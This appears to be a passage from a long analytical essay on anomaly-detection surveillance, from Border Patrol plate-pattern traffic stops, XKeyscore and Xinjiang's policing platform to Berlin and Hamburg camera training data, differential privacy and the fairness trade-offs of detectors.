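Former officials told Tau and Burke that the agency searches the records for vehicles' "patterns of life" and for abnormal routes, such as one that seems to avoid a checkpoint. Software flags unusual patterns, and a person then inspects them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) traces the term "patterns of life" to the Iraq war, when US forces used aerial surveillance to look for people planting roadside bombs.

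The Border Patrol has also written its own criteria for suspicion, which include driving on backcountry roads, using a rental car and making a short trip to the border region. The programme therefore seems to combine an anomaly detector with an event list, but the reporters couldn't find out how the software defines an odd route or a quick turnaround. One former official compared it to the hunches agents used to develop in the field.

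Smugglers probably make quick trips to the border, but so do many other people. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over* (Stanley, 2026), a report for the ACLU, collects more cases from drivers and the press. Some don't involve the Border Patrol, and it isn't always clear whether software or an officer first flagged the driver.

| Pattern | What the driver was doing | Who else might drive this way |
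|---|---|---|
| Houston to a town near the border, and back the next day | Attending a business meeting | Sales staff, repair workers, relatives of people near the border |
| South Carolina to the Mexican border with a trailer | Delivering parcels to families in Mexico | Couriers, seasonal workers, people moving house |
| A long route through several states | Taking a road trip between jobs | Musicians, retired people in camper vans, people visiting scattered family |
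| Frequent trips to casinos | Gambling legally | Casino employees |
| Repeated trips between Wisconsin and Michigan | Travelling to a state where marijuana is legal, which police found suspicious | Separated parents, long-distance couples |

The driver on the road trip was Grace Knowles, whom an officer stopped in 2025 on her way to Florida. By her account, he said a scan of her plate had shown suspicious travel patterns. He also doubted that she had been in New Orleans, because a gap in camera coverage meant his system showed no sightings of her car there. She cleared up the doubt with a pamphlet from a whiskey museum.

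Comparing drivers with their own past would not solve the problem. Someone whose mother falls ill 200 miles away starts making long trips at odd hours, which is unusual for that driver. A long-distance couple makes such trips every month, so the trips are normal for the couple but unusual in the population. People with a regular commute, their own car and family nearby are the least likely to be flagged under either comparison.

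### A tip, then a traffic offence

A flagged route isn't an offence in itself, so the Border Patrol tips off local police, who follow the car until they have a reason to stop it. They may cite speeding, a missed turn signal, dark windows or an air freshener hanging from the mirror. Officers call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops because they hide the real reason for stopping the car. Joel Babb, a sheriff's deputy in Bexar County, Texas, testified that under the state's traffic code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

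Officers then question the driver about the journey, work and passengers. They can search the car only if the driver consents or they have good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The ACLU says that intimidated drivers often consent, and that when drivers refuse, officers use bogus alerts from sniffer dogs to justify a search.

An officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, the courier from South Carolina, in February 2025 for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The Border Patrol had asked for the stop. Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search, which found no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers in Latino communities who usually pay that way. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped an attempt to keep the cash and the vehicle.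 The employer estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees.

The man's route and his cash both followed from his job as a courier for migrant families, so once that job was known, the cash gave little further reason to suspect him. The officer may have seen them as two separate reasons for suspicion.

Federal agents knew that Alek Schott, the man with the business meeting, had stayed overnight at a hotel about 80 miles from the border and met a female colleague there in the morning. Babb stopped him in March 2022, supposedly for drifting out of his lane. Schott refused a search, so Babb called for a dog. According to Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026), body camera footage shows the handler gesturing upwards just before the dog put its paws on the truck. Deputies searched the truck for 40 minutes and found nothing.

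*Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff's Illegal AI Spying Scheme* (Charles, 2026) reports that Babb got the tip through a WhatsApp group where federal agents and Texas deputies discuss vehicles, and that he knew the sender only as "Kiki". A deputy with such a tip knows almost nothing else about the driver before the stop, whereas the child welfare staff in Allegheny County could catch wrong scores because they had other information about the family.

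### How often is the Border Patrol right?

CBP says it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that federal law, the constitution and "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework" govern their use. It won't give details of how it uses them, citing national security. It has a reasonable case for some secrecy, because smugglers who knew the exact criteria could avoid matching them, but it could publish its success rate without revealing the criteria.

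Accounts of how often the programme finds contraband conflict. A former agent in California told Tau and Burke that it did so 85 per cent of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official in another sector knew of no successful seizure based solely on plate patterns. After searching Schott's truck, Babb said, "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 drivers on a road carry contraband, and that the tips lead police to search 90 of them. If 85 per cent of all searches succeed, police also search about 16 innocent drivers, or one in every 6,300 innocent drivers on the road. If only 10 per cent succeed, they search 810, or one in 123. One experienced agent who acted only on the strongest patterns might have reached an 85 per cent success rate, but a programme that treats rental cars and quick trips as suspicious would be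 unlikely to do so everywhere.

Four days after the investigation appeared, Senator Edward Markey wrote to CBP to demand that it stop using the system. In the letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2025), he asked CBP to say by 15 December 2025 whether it had tested the software's accuracy before using it, how many flags had led to stops or arrests, and whether it tracks flags that prove wrong. Those figures would be enough to calculate precision if CBP also counted drivers whom police let go with a warning.

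### Bank records and a jury's verdict

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams also search financial data. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* describes how this affected Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana in May. An analyst had seen "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" and looked at Olson's criminal record. A highway patrol sergeant then stopped him for an obstructed number plate. Officers charged him with driving under the influence, and authorities later charged him with possessing marijuana with intent to sell.

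Unlike the stops in Texas, this one led to criminal charges. *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, an analysis by the privacy group EPIC, describes the teams as targeting "anomalous" finances. But the analyst described a resemblance to known drug cases, which sounds more like a risk model than anomaly detection. CBP won't say what financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants. If the data include banks' reports of suspicious customers, any bias in whom the banks report could also affect whom the police stop.

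Schott sued, and on 28 September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable. According to Putman's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (2026), the verdict centred on evidence that the alleged traffic violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. Schott's lawyers, in the Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026), present the verdict more broadly as a defeat for mass surveillance of drivers, but the narrower reading seems safer.

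Schott could prove the first point because he had a dashcam. Gutierrez Lugo, who was apparently driving five miles an hour over the limit, would have had a harder case. The jury awarded Schott $76. Courts have generally allowed police to record license plates on public roads.

### Pattern searches for sale

Local police forces can buy a service that searches for patterns, rather than rely on the Border Patrol. Flock Safety, which sells one, has about 120,000 cameras in the United States, by the ACLU's count. *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a feature that Flock has advertised as Multi-State Insights, which alerts police when "suspect vehicles" appear in several states. Flock says the feature helps uncover human trafficking, drug trafficking and organised shoplifting. Other features find vehicles that often travel together or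 appear at several locations.

If a vehicle is "suspect" because police already have evidence against the driver, the alert helps with an existing investigation. If crossing several state lines is enough to make it suspect, the suspicion comes from the software, which is how Stanley understands the feature. In either case, the feature as described looks more like a written rule than an anomaly detector.

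A feature that links vehicles seen together also links vehicles whose drivers have innocent reasons to be in the same place. Colleagues who share a shift, parents at the same school and members of a congregation all arrive and leave at about the same time every week. One suspected person could therefore draw attention to many others.

Flock says its technology supported more than a million investigations and incidents in 2025. More than 40 per cent of the customers it surveyed said it was involved in at least half of their recoveries of stolen vehicles. Both figures cover the whole product, not just its pattern searches. Finding a stolen car requires only matching a plate to a list, so success at that is no evidence that pattern searches work. The ACLU counters that less than 1 per cent of scanned vehicles have any link to wrongdoing, but that base rate doesn't show whether pattern searches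 work either, because a good detector could still pick out the right vehicles.

Police forces across the country regularly enter "pattern of life" as the purpose of a search in Flock's system, according to search logs obtained by the ACLU of Massachusetts. The logs show that officers look up people's routines, but not whether an automatic alert prompted them or what they found. Stanley also cites files that *Wired* obtained in 2026 on a newer Flock system, which some forces already use. It lets officers ask an AI open-ended questions about plate records, arrest records, case files and data bought from brokers. An officer could ask for "suspicious" drivers without defining the word, which would raise the same difficulty as asking a language model whether to call the police.

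Pattern searches sometimes find criminals. Slashdot's *AI Watches Millions of Cars*, a summary of a 2023 *Forbes* story, describes how police in New York State searched 1.6 billion plate records and picked out David Zayas, whose nine trips from Massachusetts resembled a drug trafficker's. *Forbes* reported that officers found crack cocaine and a gun in his car, and that he pleaded guilty. One case can't show how often such searches are right, and prosecutors have no reason to file papers about drivers who made similar trips with nothing illegal in their cars.

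### A language out of place

Intelligence agencies were searching communications in a similar way long before this. In July 2013 the *Guardian* published training slides leaked by Edward Snowden about XKeyscore, a tool that analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to search intercepted internet traffic. According to a 2008 slide, analysts could find a terrorist cell with no connection to any known address or account by looking for "anomalous events", such as someone whose language is out of place for the region, someone who uses encryption, or someone who searches the web for suspicious material.

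The advice addresses a real problem, since a search that starts from known terrorists would miss such a cell. But an analyst decides what would be odd and then searches for it. The three examples therefore amount to a short list of events to look for, and the last doesn't define "suspicious".

Another slide uses the example of a German speaker in Pakistan. This person could be a terrorist recruit from Hamburg, an engineer, an aid worker, a journalist, or someone who grew up in Germany and is visiting a grandmother. A search for languages out of place will mostly find migrants and their families, because migration is the usual reason people speak a language far from where it is common.

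A written rule about what counts as abnormal can quickly go out of date, as encryption shows. In 2008 relatively few people deliberately encrypted their messages, and they included lawyers, reporters and dissidents as well as criminals. In 2016 WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for about a billion users. A fixed rule against encryption would have flagged those users, while an anomaly detector with an up-to-date baseline would have stopped treating encryption as unusual.

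According to the slides, XKeyscore had led to the capture of more than 300 terrorists by 2008. Calculating the tool's precision would also require knowing how many people analysts examined. A false lead may take an analyst only a few minutes to check, but people examined in secret can't explain unusual behavior such as speaking German. After the leak, the NSA said that it used XKeyscore only against legitimate foreign intelligence targets and that it limited and audited analysts' access.

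### Too much electricity

Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China where many people are Uyghurs or other Muslims, have used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' visits to homes. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) reports on a reverse-engineered copy of the phone app that officers used with the system.

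The app's code lists 36 types of people for officers to watch. They include people who rarely socialise with their neighbours, who often avoid using the front door, or who enthusiastically collect money for mosques. Police also looked into people who used too much electricity, drove a car registered to someone else, stayed abroad too long, or had any of 51 network tools on their phones, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks.

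When the platform flagged someone, it sent a task to a local officer, who would question the person and might search their phone. If the flag was for high electricity use, the officer recorded an explanation, such as new appliances or building work. The officer then reported whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further investigation.

Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the system probably rests on simple conditional rules, such as having an officer investigate if a driver isn't the car's registered owner. Such a system mainly checks for events on a list, though flagging someone for using "too much" electricity requires a baseline of ordinary use.

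In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to police bulletins that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for the detention camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

The same state chose the signs of guilt and decided who was guilty, so the share of flagged people it detained does not show how accurate the flags were. Counting every detention as a correct flag would give a precision of 67 per cent, higher than for most systems described so far. Elsewhere, a person can usually answer a flag with an innocent explanation, as Knowles did with her pamphlet, but a Uyghur who explained that he gave money to a mosque because he was devout would have confirmed the suspicion.

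This is an extreme case of the problems with a baseline. Praying and fasting were common among Uyghurs, so a detector trained only on local habits would not have treated them as anomalies. The government set a different norm and punished people who departed from it. As others stopped praying and fasting out of fear, these habits would have become rare in the data, and an ordinary anomaly detector might then have flagged them without any rule about religion.

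In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees whom the platform had flagged in Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. It concluded that the vast majority were flagged for lawful, non-violent behaviour. One woman was flagged because she had received calls from a sister abroad. The Chinese government has defended its policies in Xinjiang as a response to terrorism, and the region did suffer deadly attacks. The government also said that everyone in the training centres had "graduated" by the end of 2019. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

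### Compared with colleagues

Employers search for unusual patterns on a smaller scale, usually for routine security. A thief who steals an employee's password will probably not behave like that employee, and someone about to join a competitor may copy an unusual number of files. Many companies therefore use software known as user and entity behaviour analytics, which contains anomaly detectors in the strict sense. Microsoft's Sentinel, for example, compares users with their own past behaviour, their peers and the whole organisation. It identifies peers partly from shared security groups and mailing lists. These products typically flag a log-in at an odd hour or from a new country, the first use of a program, or a very large download.

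The software makes different innocent employees stand out depending on whether it compares them with their colleagues or with their own past. Suppose it counts evening log-ins, and colleagues average 2 a month with a standard deviation of 2. A father who works after his children are asleep averages 12, with the same standard deviation. In a typical month, he matches his own average but is 5 standard deviations above his colleagues'. If another employee's mother falls ill and that employee's evening log-ins rise from 2 to 12, the increase is 5 standard deviations on both comparisons. The software is most likely to flag this employee in the first weeks of the family crisis, before it adapts to the new routine.

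Religious practice and illness can cause similar errors. A Muslim employee may change working hours during Ramadan, and software whose baseline covers only the previous few months will treat the change as new every year. A Jewish employee who doesn't work on the Sabbath may catch up late on Saturday night. An employee with a fluctuating illness may have no stable routine. Software that compares this employee with colleagues may flag them repeatedly, while software that compares them with their own varied past may fail to detect someone else using their stolen password.

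These effects follow from how the scores work, but there is little evidence of how often they happen. Researchers often test such detectors on artificial records because companies rarely share real ones. A widely used collection from Carnegie Mellon University includes a version with 1,000 simulated employees, 70 of whom are malicious. In one scenario, an employee who never used to work after hours starts to do so, copies files to a removable drive and leaks them. Researchers can use such data to test whether a detector finds the simulated thief, but not to measure how often it would flag a real employee who has started working at night because they are caring for a parent.

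Most of the other evidence is complaints and arguments based on how the software is designed, and much of it concerns productivity monitoring rather than security software. In 2019 three Somali Muslim women at an Amazon warehouse in Minnesota complained to the federal agency that handles job discrimination. Among other things, they said they feared punishment for taking time to pray while the company tracked their work rate. Amazon replied that short prayer breaks were paid and that it would adjust its productivity targets for longer ones. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, argued in *Ableism and Disability Discrimination in New Surveillance Technologies* (2022) that software that tracks pace and breaks can penalise disabled workers. Neither source gives a false positive rate.

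A flag for a single odd log-in probably leads only to a look at the logs, usually without the employee hearing of it. Flags are more worrying if the software adds them up into a risk score that a manager can see, because a carer's flags will accumulate even if each one is harmless. An employer could check for this by comparing flag rates among staff with and without approved flexible hours. To do the same for religion or disability, it would need records of who prays and who is ill, which many employees would rather not give to the people monitoring them.

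## How much privacy does it cost to learn what is normal?

A detective traditionally starts with a suspect and then collects records about that person. An anomaly detector needs a baseline of ordinary behaviour, which has to come from ordinary people, so the institution using it collects records about everyone and looks for suspects afterwards. It has to keep more records to detect subtler anomalies. For example, the police need a driver's earlier journeys to notice that a new one is odd for that driver.

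The argument is weaker where the records would exist anyway. Medicare can't pay a claim without receiving it, so comparing claims uses the data in a new way but doesn't require collecting more. The argument hardly applies to Medicare's rule against billing for more than 24 hours in a day, which can be enforced without records of other people.

It can also fail for cameras. Suppose the software divides the picture into squares and keeps one number for each, the usual amount of motion, which it updates with every frame:

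new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × current motion

At ten frames a second, a frame's influence falls to a quarter of 1 per cent of its original value within ten minutes. The software can discard each frame immediately and still detect a car on a footpath. The camera still films everyone, and an alarm still shows somebody to an officer, but the system doesn't build up a history of anyone. It can't detect that the same person has come back five times, because that requires linking separate moments.

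### Keeping records of people who did nothing

The privacy argument is strongest against systems that keep records nobody would otherwise have kept. Holding such records puts people at risk because the records can leak. Reuter (2026) mentions in *Berliner Verhaltensscanner sollen Privatfirmen mit Echtdaten füttern* that the police specification for the guarded buildings became public after attackers broke into the Berlin city administration's systems and posted documents online. A leak of a month of video would be more serious than a leak of these procurement papers.

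The draft of Berlin's police law lets police keep video footage for a month. Previously, they had to delete footage from guarded buildings immediately, and the usual maximum elsewhere was 48 hours. The city's data protection commissioner (BlnBDI) objected in *Stellungnahme der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum Gesetzentwurf* (2025) that the draft gave no reason for the extension, although nearly everyone on such footage has done nothing to prompt the recording. The draft also let police run behaviour detection on stored recordings. Someone who crosses a square twice a day appears about 4 times in 48 hours of video and 60 times in a month, which is enough to show a routine.

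Removing names from data protects privacy less than it seems to. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people, with the time rounded to the hour and the place to the nearest antenna. Four points, each a time and a place, were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people. Anyone who knows where a person was at four different times, perhaps from social media, could find the rest of that person's movements in the data.

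Unusual people are the easiest to identify from a few known habits. In a city of a million where habits are independent, someone with three habits that are each shared by half the population has all three in common with about 125,000 others. Someone with three habits that are each shared by one person in a hundred is probably the only person with all three. That rarity also gives the second person a high score from a density-based detector, which scores records higher when few others lie nearby.

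Combining everyone's records into totals doesn't always protect privacy. In 2017 the fitness company Strava published a world map of its users' combined exercise routes. In cities the routes merged into a blur, but in parts of Syria and Afghanistan the only joggers with the app were foreign soldiers, and the map showed the outlines of their bases.

Leaving unusual records out isn't safe either. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, removed the examples that an attacker could most easily recognise as part of an image classifier's training data. Other examples that had been safe then became easy to recognise.

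### What a deviation gives away

A second harm is that a departure from the baseline can suggest something private about a person. Weekly visits to a pharmacy suggest a chronic illness, and working hours that shift every Ramadan suggest a religion, even if the data records neither fact. BlnBDI made a similar point about mobile phone location data, which the draft law would let police combine with other files. The resulting movement profiles would allow conclusions about people's politics, relationships and personal habits.

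The inference can also be wrong, and to correct it the person usually has to reveal more private information. The employee whose evening log-ins rise has to tell a manager that her mother is ill. Danish pensioners had to explain whether they ate together. People with ordinary lives rarely have to give such explanations, because the software rarely flags them.

### From passer-by to training clip

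Berlin law allows the police to reuse personal data they already hold to train and test AI systems. Asked by the Left party, the city government said it would use irreversibly anonymised data unless anonymisation would defeat the purpose of the training. Reuter reports that when the data isn't anonymised, identifiable footage may go to private firms such as Staige, which makes the software used at Kottbusser Tor.

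The exception could cover a great deal. Software that recognises behaviour has to learn how bodies move, and a clip altered enough to hide that would teach it little. BlnBDI considers effective anonymisation of behavioural data very laborious or impossible, and therefore expects police to use identifiable data systematically. It raised several other objections to the draft:

- The training power doesn't exclude data about bystanders.
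- Police may keep data for training beyond the normal deletion date, and nobody has explained how to remove a person's data from a trained model.
- Police may pass data to a company if doing the work themselves would take disproportionate effort, so cost can outweigh protection.
- The company may go on using the trained model if the police agree.

Parliament added one restriction before passing the law in December 2025. Police may not use the footage to train or test software that identifies people remotely by their bodies or faces. *Stellungnahme zur Novellierung des Allgemeinen Sicherheits- und Ordnungsgesetzes Berlin (ASOG Bln)*, an analysis by the Berlin research institute Weizenbaum-Institut, welcomes this but recommends tighter limits on other training. People who cross the square may still help improve a commercial product without being asked or paid. The Left and the Greens have included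 the training power in their court challenge.

Developers can use generated or staged scenes to reduce their need for footage of passers-by. Schwarzbeck (2026) reports in *Für die Überwachungs-KI gibt es nie genug Gewalt* that Staige trained its software largely on AI-generated videos, along with some real scenes, and presents this as a way to enlarge the training set without breaching data protection. Mannheim's police have staged 2,000 fights for the cameras and think they need another 8,000. Both methods may produce worse software. Heiko Paulheim, a professor of data science in Mannheim, compares this to training software on children's drawings of cats and then showing it photographs. He also warns that a video generator may reproduce stereotypes, such as a dark-skinned attacker. In three sample clips on Staige's website, the people supposedly fighting don't appear to touch.

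Hamburg chose real footage after its software, which had learned from Mannheim's videos, raised too many false alarms. In one two-month period, police considered only 11 of 1,140 alerts relevant, or about 1 per cent, according to the Weizenbaum-Institut. Police now select scenes from two squares and send them to the Fraunhofer institute that develops the software. The institute received the first batch on 8 January 2026. The city's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had to ask repeatedly for the documents it reviewed but found no fundamental objection, according to its *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026). Only a few vetted staff can see the clips, on a secured network. Signs with QR codes inform people on the squares.

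The two authorities disagree less than it appears, because Hamburg's reviewed one project with a named recipient, a stated purpose and a planned end in August 2026, while Berlin's reviewed a general power with none of these limits.

Hamburg's weakest reassurance is that its clips can't be recovered from the model. Fraunhofer told HmbBfDI that the model stores only abstract parameters, and that Hamburg's clips make up so little of the training data that recovering one is practically impossible. This is plausible for a typical clip, but models tend to memorise examples that resemble no others, so the clips' small share of the data is less reassuring for someone who moves in an unusual way. An attacker who can't reconstruct a clip may still be able to tell that it was in the training data.

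The scenes police select include false alarms, because the software has to learn from its mistakes. People whose harmless behaviour triggered an alert are therefore among the most likely to have their footage kept for months. The Weizenbaum-Institut also fears that the need for training data may become a reason to put cameras in more places.

### Do people behave differently when they are watched?

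The fourth harm is self-censorship, or the chilling effect, in which people avoid doing lawful things because someone might notice. According to the explanatory notes to Berlin's draft law, which BlnBDI quotes, anyone who wants to avoid being filmed can avoid the places concerned. This is close to an admission that some people would change their habits. The commissioner replied that for some parks, avoiding those places would mean giving up the park.

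The best-known measurements compare internet use before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks suddenly made people aware of government surveillance. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) counted views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months. Views dropped abruptly after the leaks, by roughly 20 to 30 per cent depending on the method, while less sensitive articles showed no similar fall. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker) tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries. In the United States, searches that people had rated as likely to get them into trouble with the government fell by about 2 points on Google's 100-point index.

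Both studies observe what people did, which is better than asking them. But neither assigned surveillance at random, so other events could explain part of the change. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, for example, probably raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks. The studies also can't show who stopped reading or whether those people read the same material elsewhere.

In *Under Surveillance*, Stoycheff (2016) randomly assigned some of 255 participants to receive a reminder that the government monitors the internet, then asked how willing participants were to discuss US air strikes online. The reminder mainly reduced willingness among people who considered surveillance justified and believed that others disagreed with them. The study measured only what people said they would do, immediately after the reminder.

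Evidence on cameras is thinner. For *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2012) put cameras and microphones in ten Finnish households for six months. People covered themselves and moved private conversations elsewhere, but they gradually got used to being recorded. The participants were volunteers in their own homes, and the study had no comparison group.

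None of the four studies tested software that flags unusual behaviour in a public place. They make it plausible that such software would lead some people to behave more conventionally, but give no basis for estimating how many. Asking residents whether they approve of the cameras wouldn't show how many had changed their behaviour. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a stricter test from Yusaku Fujii, a Japanese engineer who favours dense camera networks with strong controls. Fujii counts people as accepting surveillance only if they say they accept it, cite a benefit or the absence of harm as their reason, and haven't changed their routes, reading, speech or attendance at gatherings. His trial, with 11 cameras and notices to 2,218 households, found positive opinions but didn't measure behaviour.

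A chilling effect would also make anyone who keeps an unusual habit stand out more, as could have happened with prayer in Xinjiang.

### Stick figures and smart cameras

Supporters of behaviour detection often say that the software analyses only the stick figures it draws over people. According to Euro Security's *Police work of the future* (2023), Hamburg said at the start of its trial that the software recorded no biometric data, did not determine age, gender or ethnicity, and did not store the data it generated.

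Reducing people to stick figures keeps faces, skin colour and clothing out of the calculation, which is an advantage. It doesn't make anyone anonymous to the police, because the camera still produces ordinary video and an officer sees it after an alert. Stick figures also carry more personal information than they appear to. In *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition* (2023), Moon, Kim and colleagues trained software on skeleton recordings alone, and it guessed people's gender correctly 87 per cent of the time and recognised individuals 80 per cent of the time. Those were good recordings of a limited set of people, so the software would do worse on street footage. But a limp or a wheelchair user's posture remains visible in any skeleton detailed enough to distinguish a punch from a wave.

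Another protection is to run the software inside the camera and send out only alerts. A central server then never receives the video, so nobody can steal it there or search it later. The protection still depends on what an alert contains and who can change the camera's settings. If each alert includes a clip, people who are often flagged lose most of the benefit.

Fujii's proposal is meant to control what leaves the system. An operator must declare the cameras, times and purpose of each request, and an independent body checks the declaration against the rules and logs it. That body can't see the footage, so it can't tell whether the declared purpose is true. As Zorz explains, an operator could falsely claim to be looking for a missing child, and only an unannounced audit would reveal the real purpose. The system would also enforce discriminatory rules if a city adopted them.

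Deleting footage quickly limits both theft and reuse, and unlike the other protections, it is easy to understand. It doesn't stop a mistaken alert from sending a patrol within a minute, and it doesn't remove what a model has already learned. It can also hurt the people it is meant to protect, because it may destroy video that would have cleared someone, and auditors can't count the events a system missed if the footage is gone.

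### Why differential privacy hides outliers

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the result of a calculation will be nearly the same whatever any one person's record contains. Take two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. A randomised calculation M satisfies the guarantee if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

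The number ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0 the record has no influence, and at ε = 1 it can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely.

For many statistics, the guarantee reduces accuracy only slightly. An agency that wants to publish how many people file claims after midnight can add random noise with a typical size of 1.4, which gives ε = 1. The noise makes little difference to a true count of 800, but if the true count is 1, it hides whether that person is in the data.

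An outlier detector has to do the opposite, because its result is meant to depend heavily on one record. The system in the first worked example flagged 90 per cent of wrongdoers and 2 per cent of innocent people. If the list of flags itself had to satisfy the guarantee at ε = 1, an unusual record could raise a person's chance of being flagged from 2 per cent to at most 5.4 per cent. The system would still flag 1,998 innocent people but catch about 5 of the 100 wrongdoers instead of 90. To keep its original performance, it would need an ε of at least ln(90/2) ≈ 3.8, which allows one record to make a flag 45 times as likely.

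An agency can avoid this by applying the guarantee only to the baseline, training the model privately and then scoring each person without protection. Nobody can then extract the records used to build the baseline from the model, but the person being scored gains nothing. *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2019) proposes a different compromise, a guarantee that strongly protects people who are normal or nearly so. Detection stays accurate, but innocent people with very unusual lives get the least protection.

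Du, Jia and Song (2020), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy*, found that private training can even improve detection when the training data contains undetected anomalies, because a model that can't learn much from any single record doesn't learn to treat a few frauds as normal. Such a model also can't learn much from a few honest people with rare habits. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured this effect in classifiers, where accuracy fell most for groups that were already poorly represented.

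The same pattern appears outside surveillance. In 2025 Google released *VaultGemma*, a language model with a billion parameters, trained so that ε was at most 2 for each short stretch of text. It scored about 11 per cent on a trivia test, compared with 40 per cent for an ordinary Google model of the same size, and 68 per cent on everyday physical reasoning, compared with 74. The two models also differed in other ways, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. But trivia depends on facts that appear rarely in the training text, and the privacy guarantee makes such facts hard to learn.

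The accuracy that police camera software loses without local footage is largely unmeasured. Hamburg's 1 per cent precision can't serve as an estimate of that loss, because the police haven't compared the same software with and without it under the same conditions.

### Learning without pooling the records

Federated learning lets several institutions, such as banks, train a model together without sharing their data. A coordinator sends the current model to each bank, which improves it on its own customers' records and returns only the changes. The coordinator then averages these changes, usually giving more weight to banks with more records. The banks could learn what money laundering looks like across the sector while each customer's payment records stay at their own bank.

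The model updates that participants send can still reveal their records. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) reconstructed training images almost exactly from the updates a participant would send, when each update came from only a few images. Cryptography can hide individual updates so that the coordinator sees only their sum, but this also makes it harder to detect a participant who sends false updates.

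Federated learning also doesn't reduce how much data each institution collects. Because the average gives more weight to large participants, a small bank that mostly serves migrants would have little influence on the shared model of a normal customer.

### Fewer human eyes

Some people think this account makes the wrong comparison, because the alternative to software is often a person watching. The American judge Richard Posner argued in 2005 that a computer can't invade anyone's privacy because it isn't sentient, and that sifting by computer keeps most private data from reaching an intelligence officer. Burkard Dregger told Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, that the control room of the city's transport company already works in a similar way. He said a picture appears there when someone enters a forbidden area or makes an unusual movement.

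Software could greatly reduce how much footage people watch. RATP's software raised about 100 alerts a day during the Olympics. If an operator looked at each for 30 seconds, they would watch for about 50 minutes a day, compared with 24 hours for a single screen that staff watch around the clock. A bored operator may also stare at women or follow people of a particular skin colour, which software that only checks for intruders on the tracks won't do.

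This protects privacy only if the other screens stay off, but at the French trial sites the software supplemented ordinary monitoring. Software also removes a practical limit on surveillance, since a city no longer needs enough staff to watch every camera it installs.

Even where fewer people are seen overall, the reduction isn't shared equally. In the late-filing example, about 60 of the 150 flags fell on the minority. If the agency opened 150 files at random instead, only about 8 would belong to the minority. Compared with random selection, the detector gives most people some privacy but makes a member of the minority about eight times as likely to have a stranger read their file.

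## Can a detector be made to treat groups fairly?

The minority in the late-filing example could reasonably ask the agency to treat both groups alike, but "alike" can mean several things. Researchers write the main candidates as formulas. Let O = 1 mean that the system flags a person, and Y = 1 that the person has done something wrong. For two groups, A and B, three common goals are:

equal flag rates: P(O = 1 | A) = P(O = 1 | B)

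equal false positive rates: P(O = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(O = 1 | Y = 0, B)

equal precision: P(Y = 1 | O = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | O = 1, B)

Equal flag rates spread investigations across groups in proportion to their size. Equal false positive rates give innocent people in either group the same risk of being flagged. Equal precision makes a flag equally strong evidence against a member of either group.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, and 100 people in A and 200 in B have done wrong. The agency's system has three settings. The loose setting catches 80 per cent of wrongdoers and flags 10 per cent of innocent people. The medium setting catches 65 per cent and flags 5 per cent, and the strict setting catches 54 per cent and flags 3 per cent.

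| Settings | Flag rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Precision, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose for both | 17% and 24% | 10% and 10% | 47% and 67% |
| Loose for A, medium for B | 17% and 17% | 10% and 5% | 47% and 76% |
| Strict for A, loose for B | 8% and 24% | 3% and 10% | 67% and 67% |

Each row meets one goal and misses the other two. Better software wouldn't remove the conflict, because the quantities depend on one another:

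f = r × (1 − p) / (1 − b)

If a detector has the same flag rate and precision for two groups, it can have the same false positive rate for both only if their base rates are also equal. The exceptions are a detector that flags nobody and one that never flags an innocent person.

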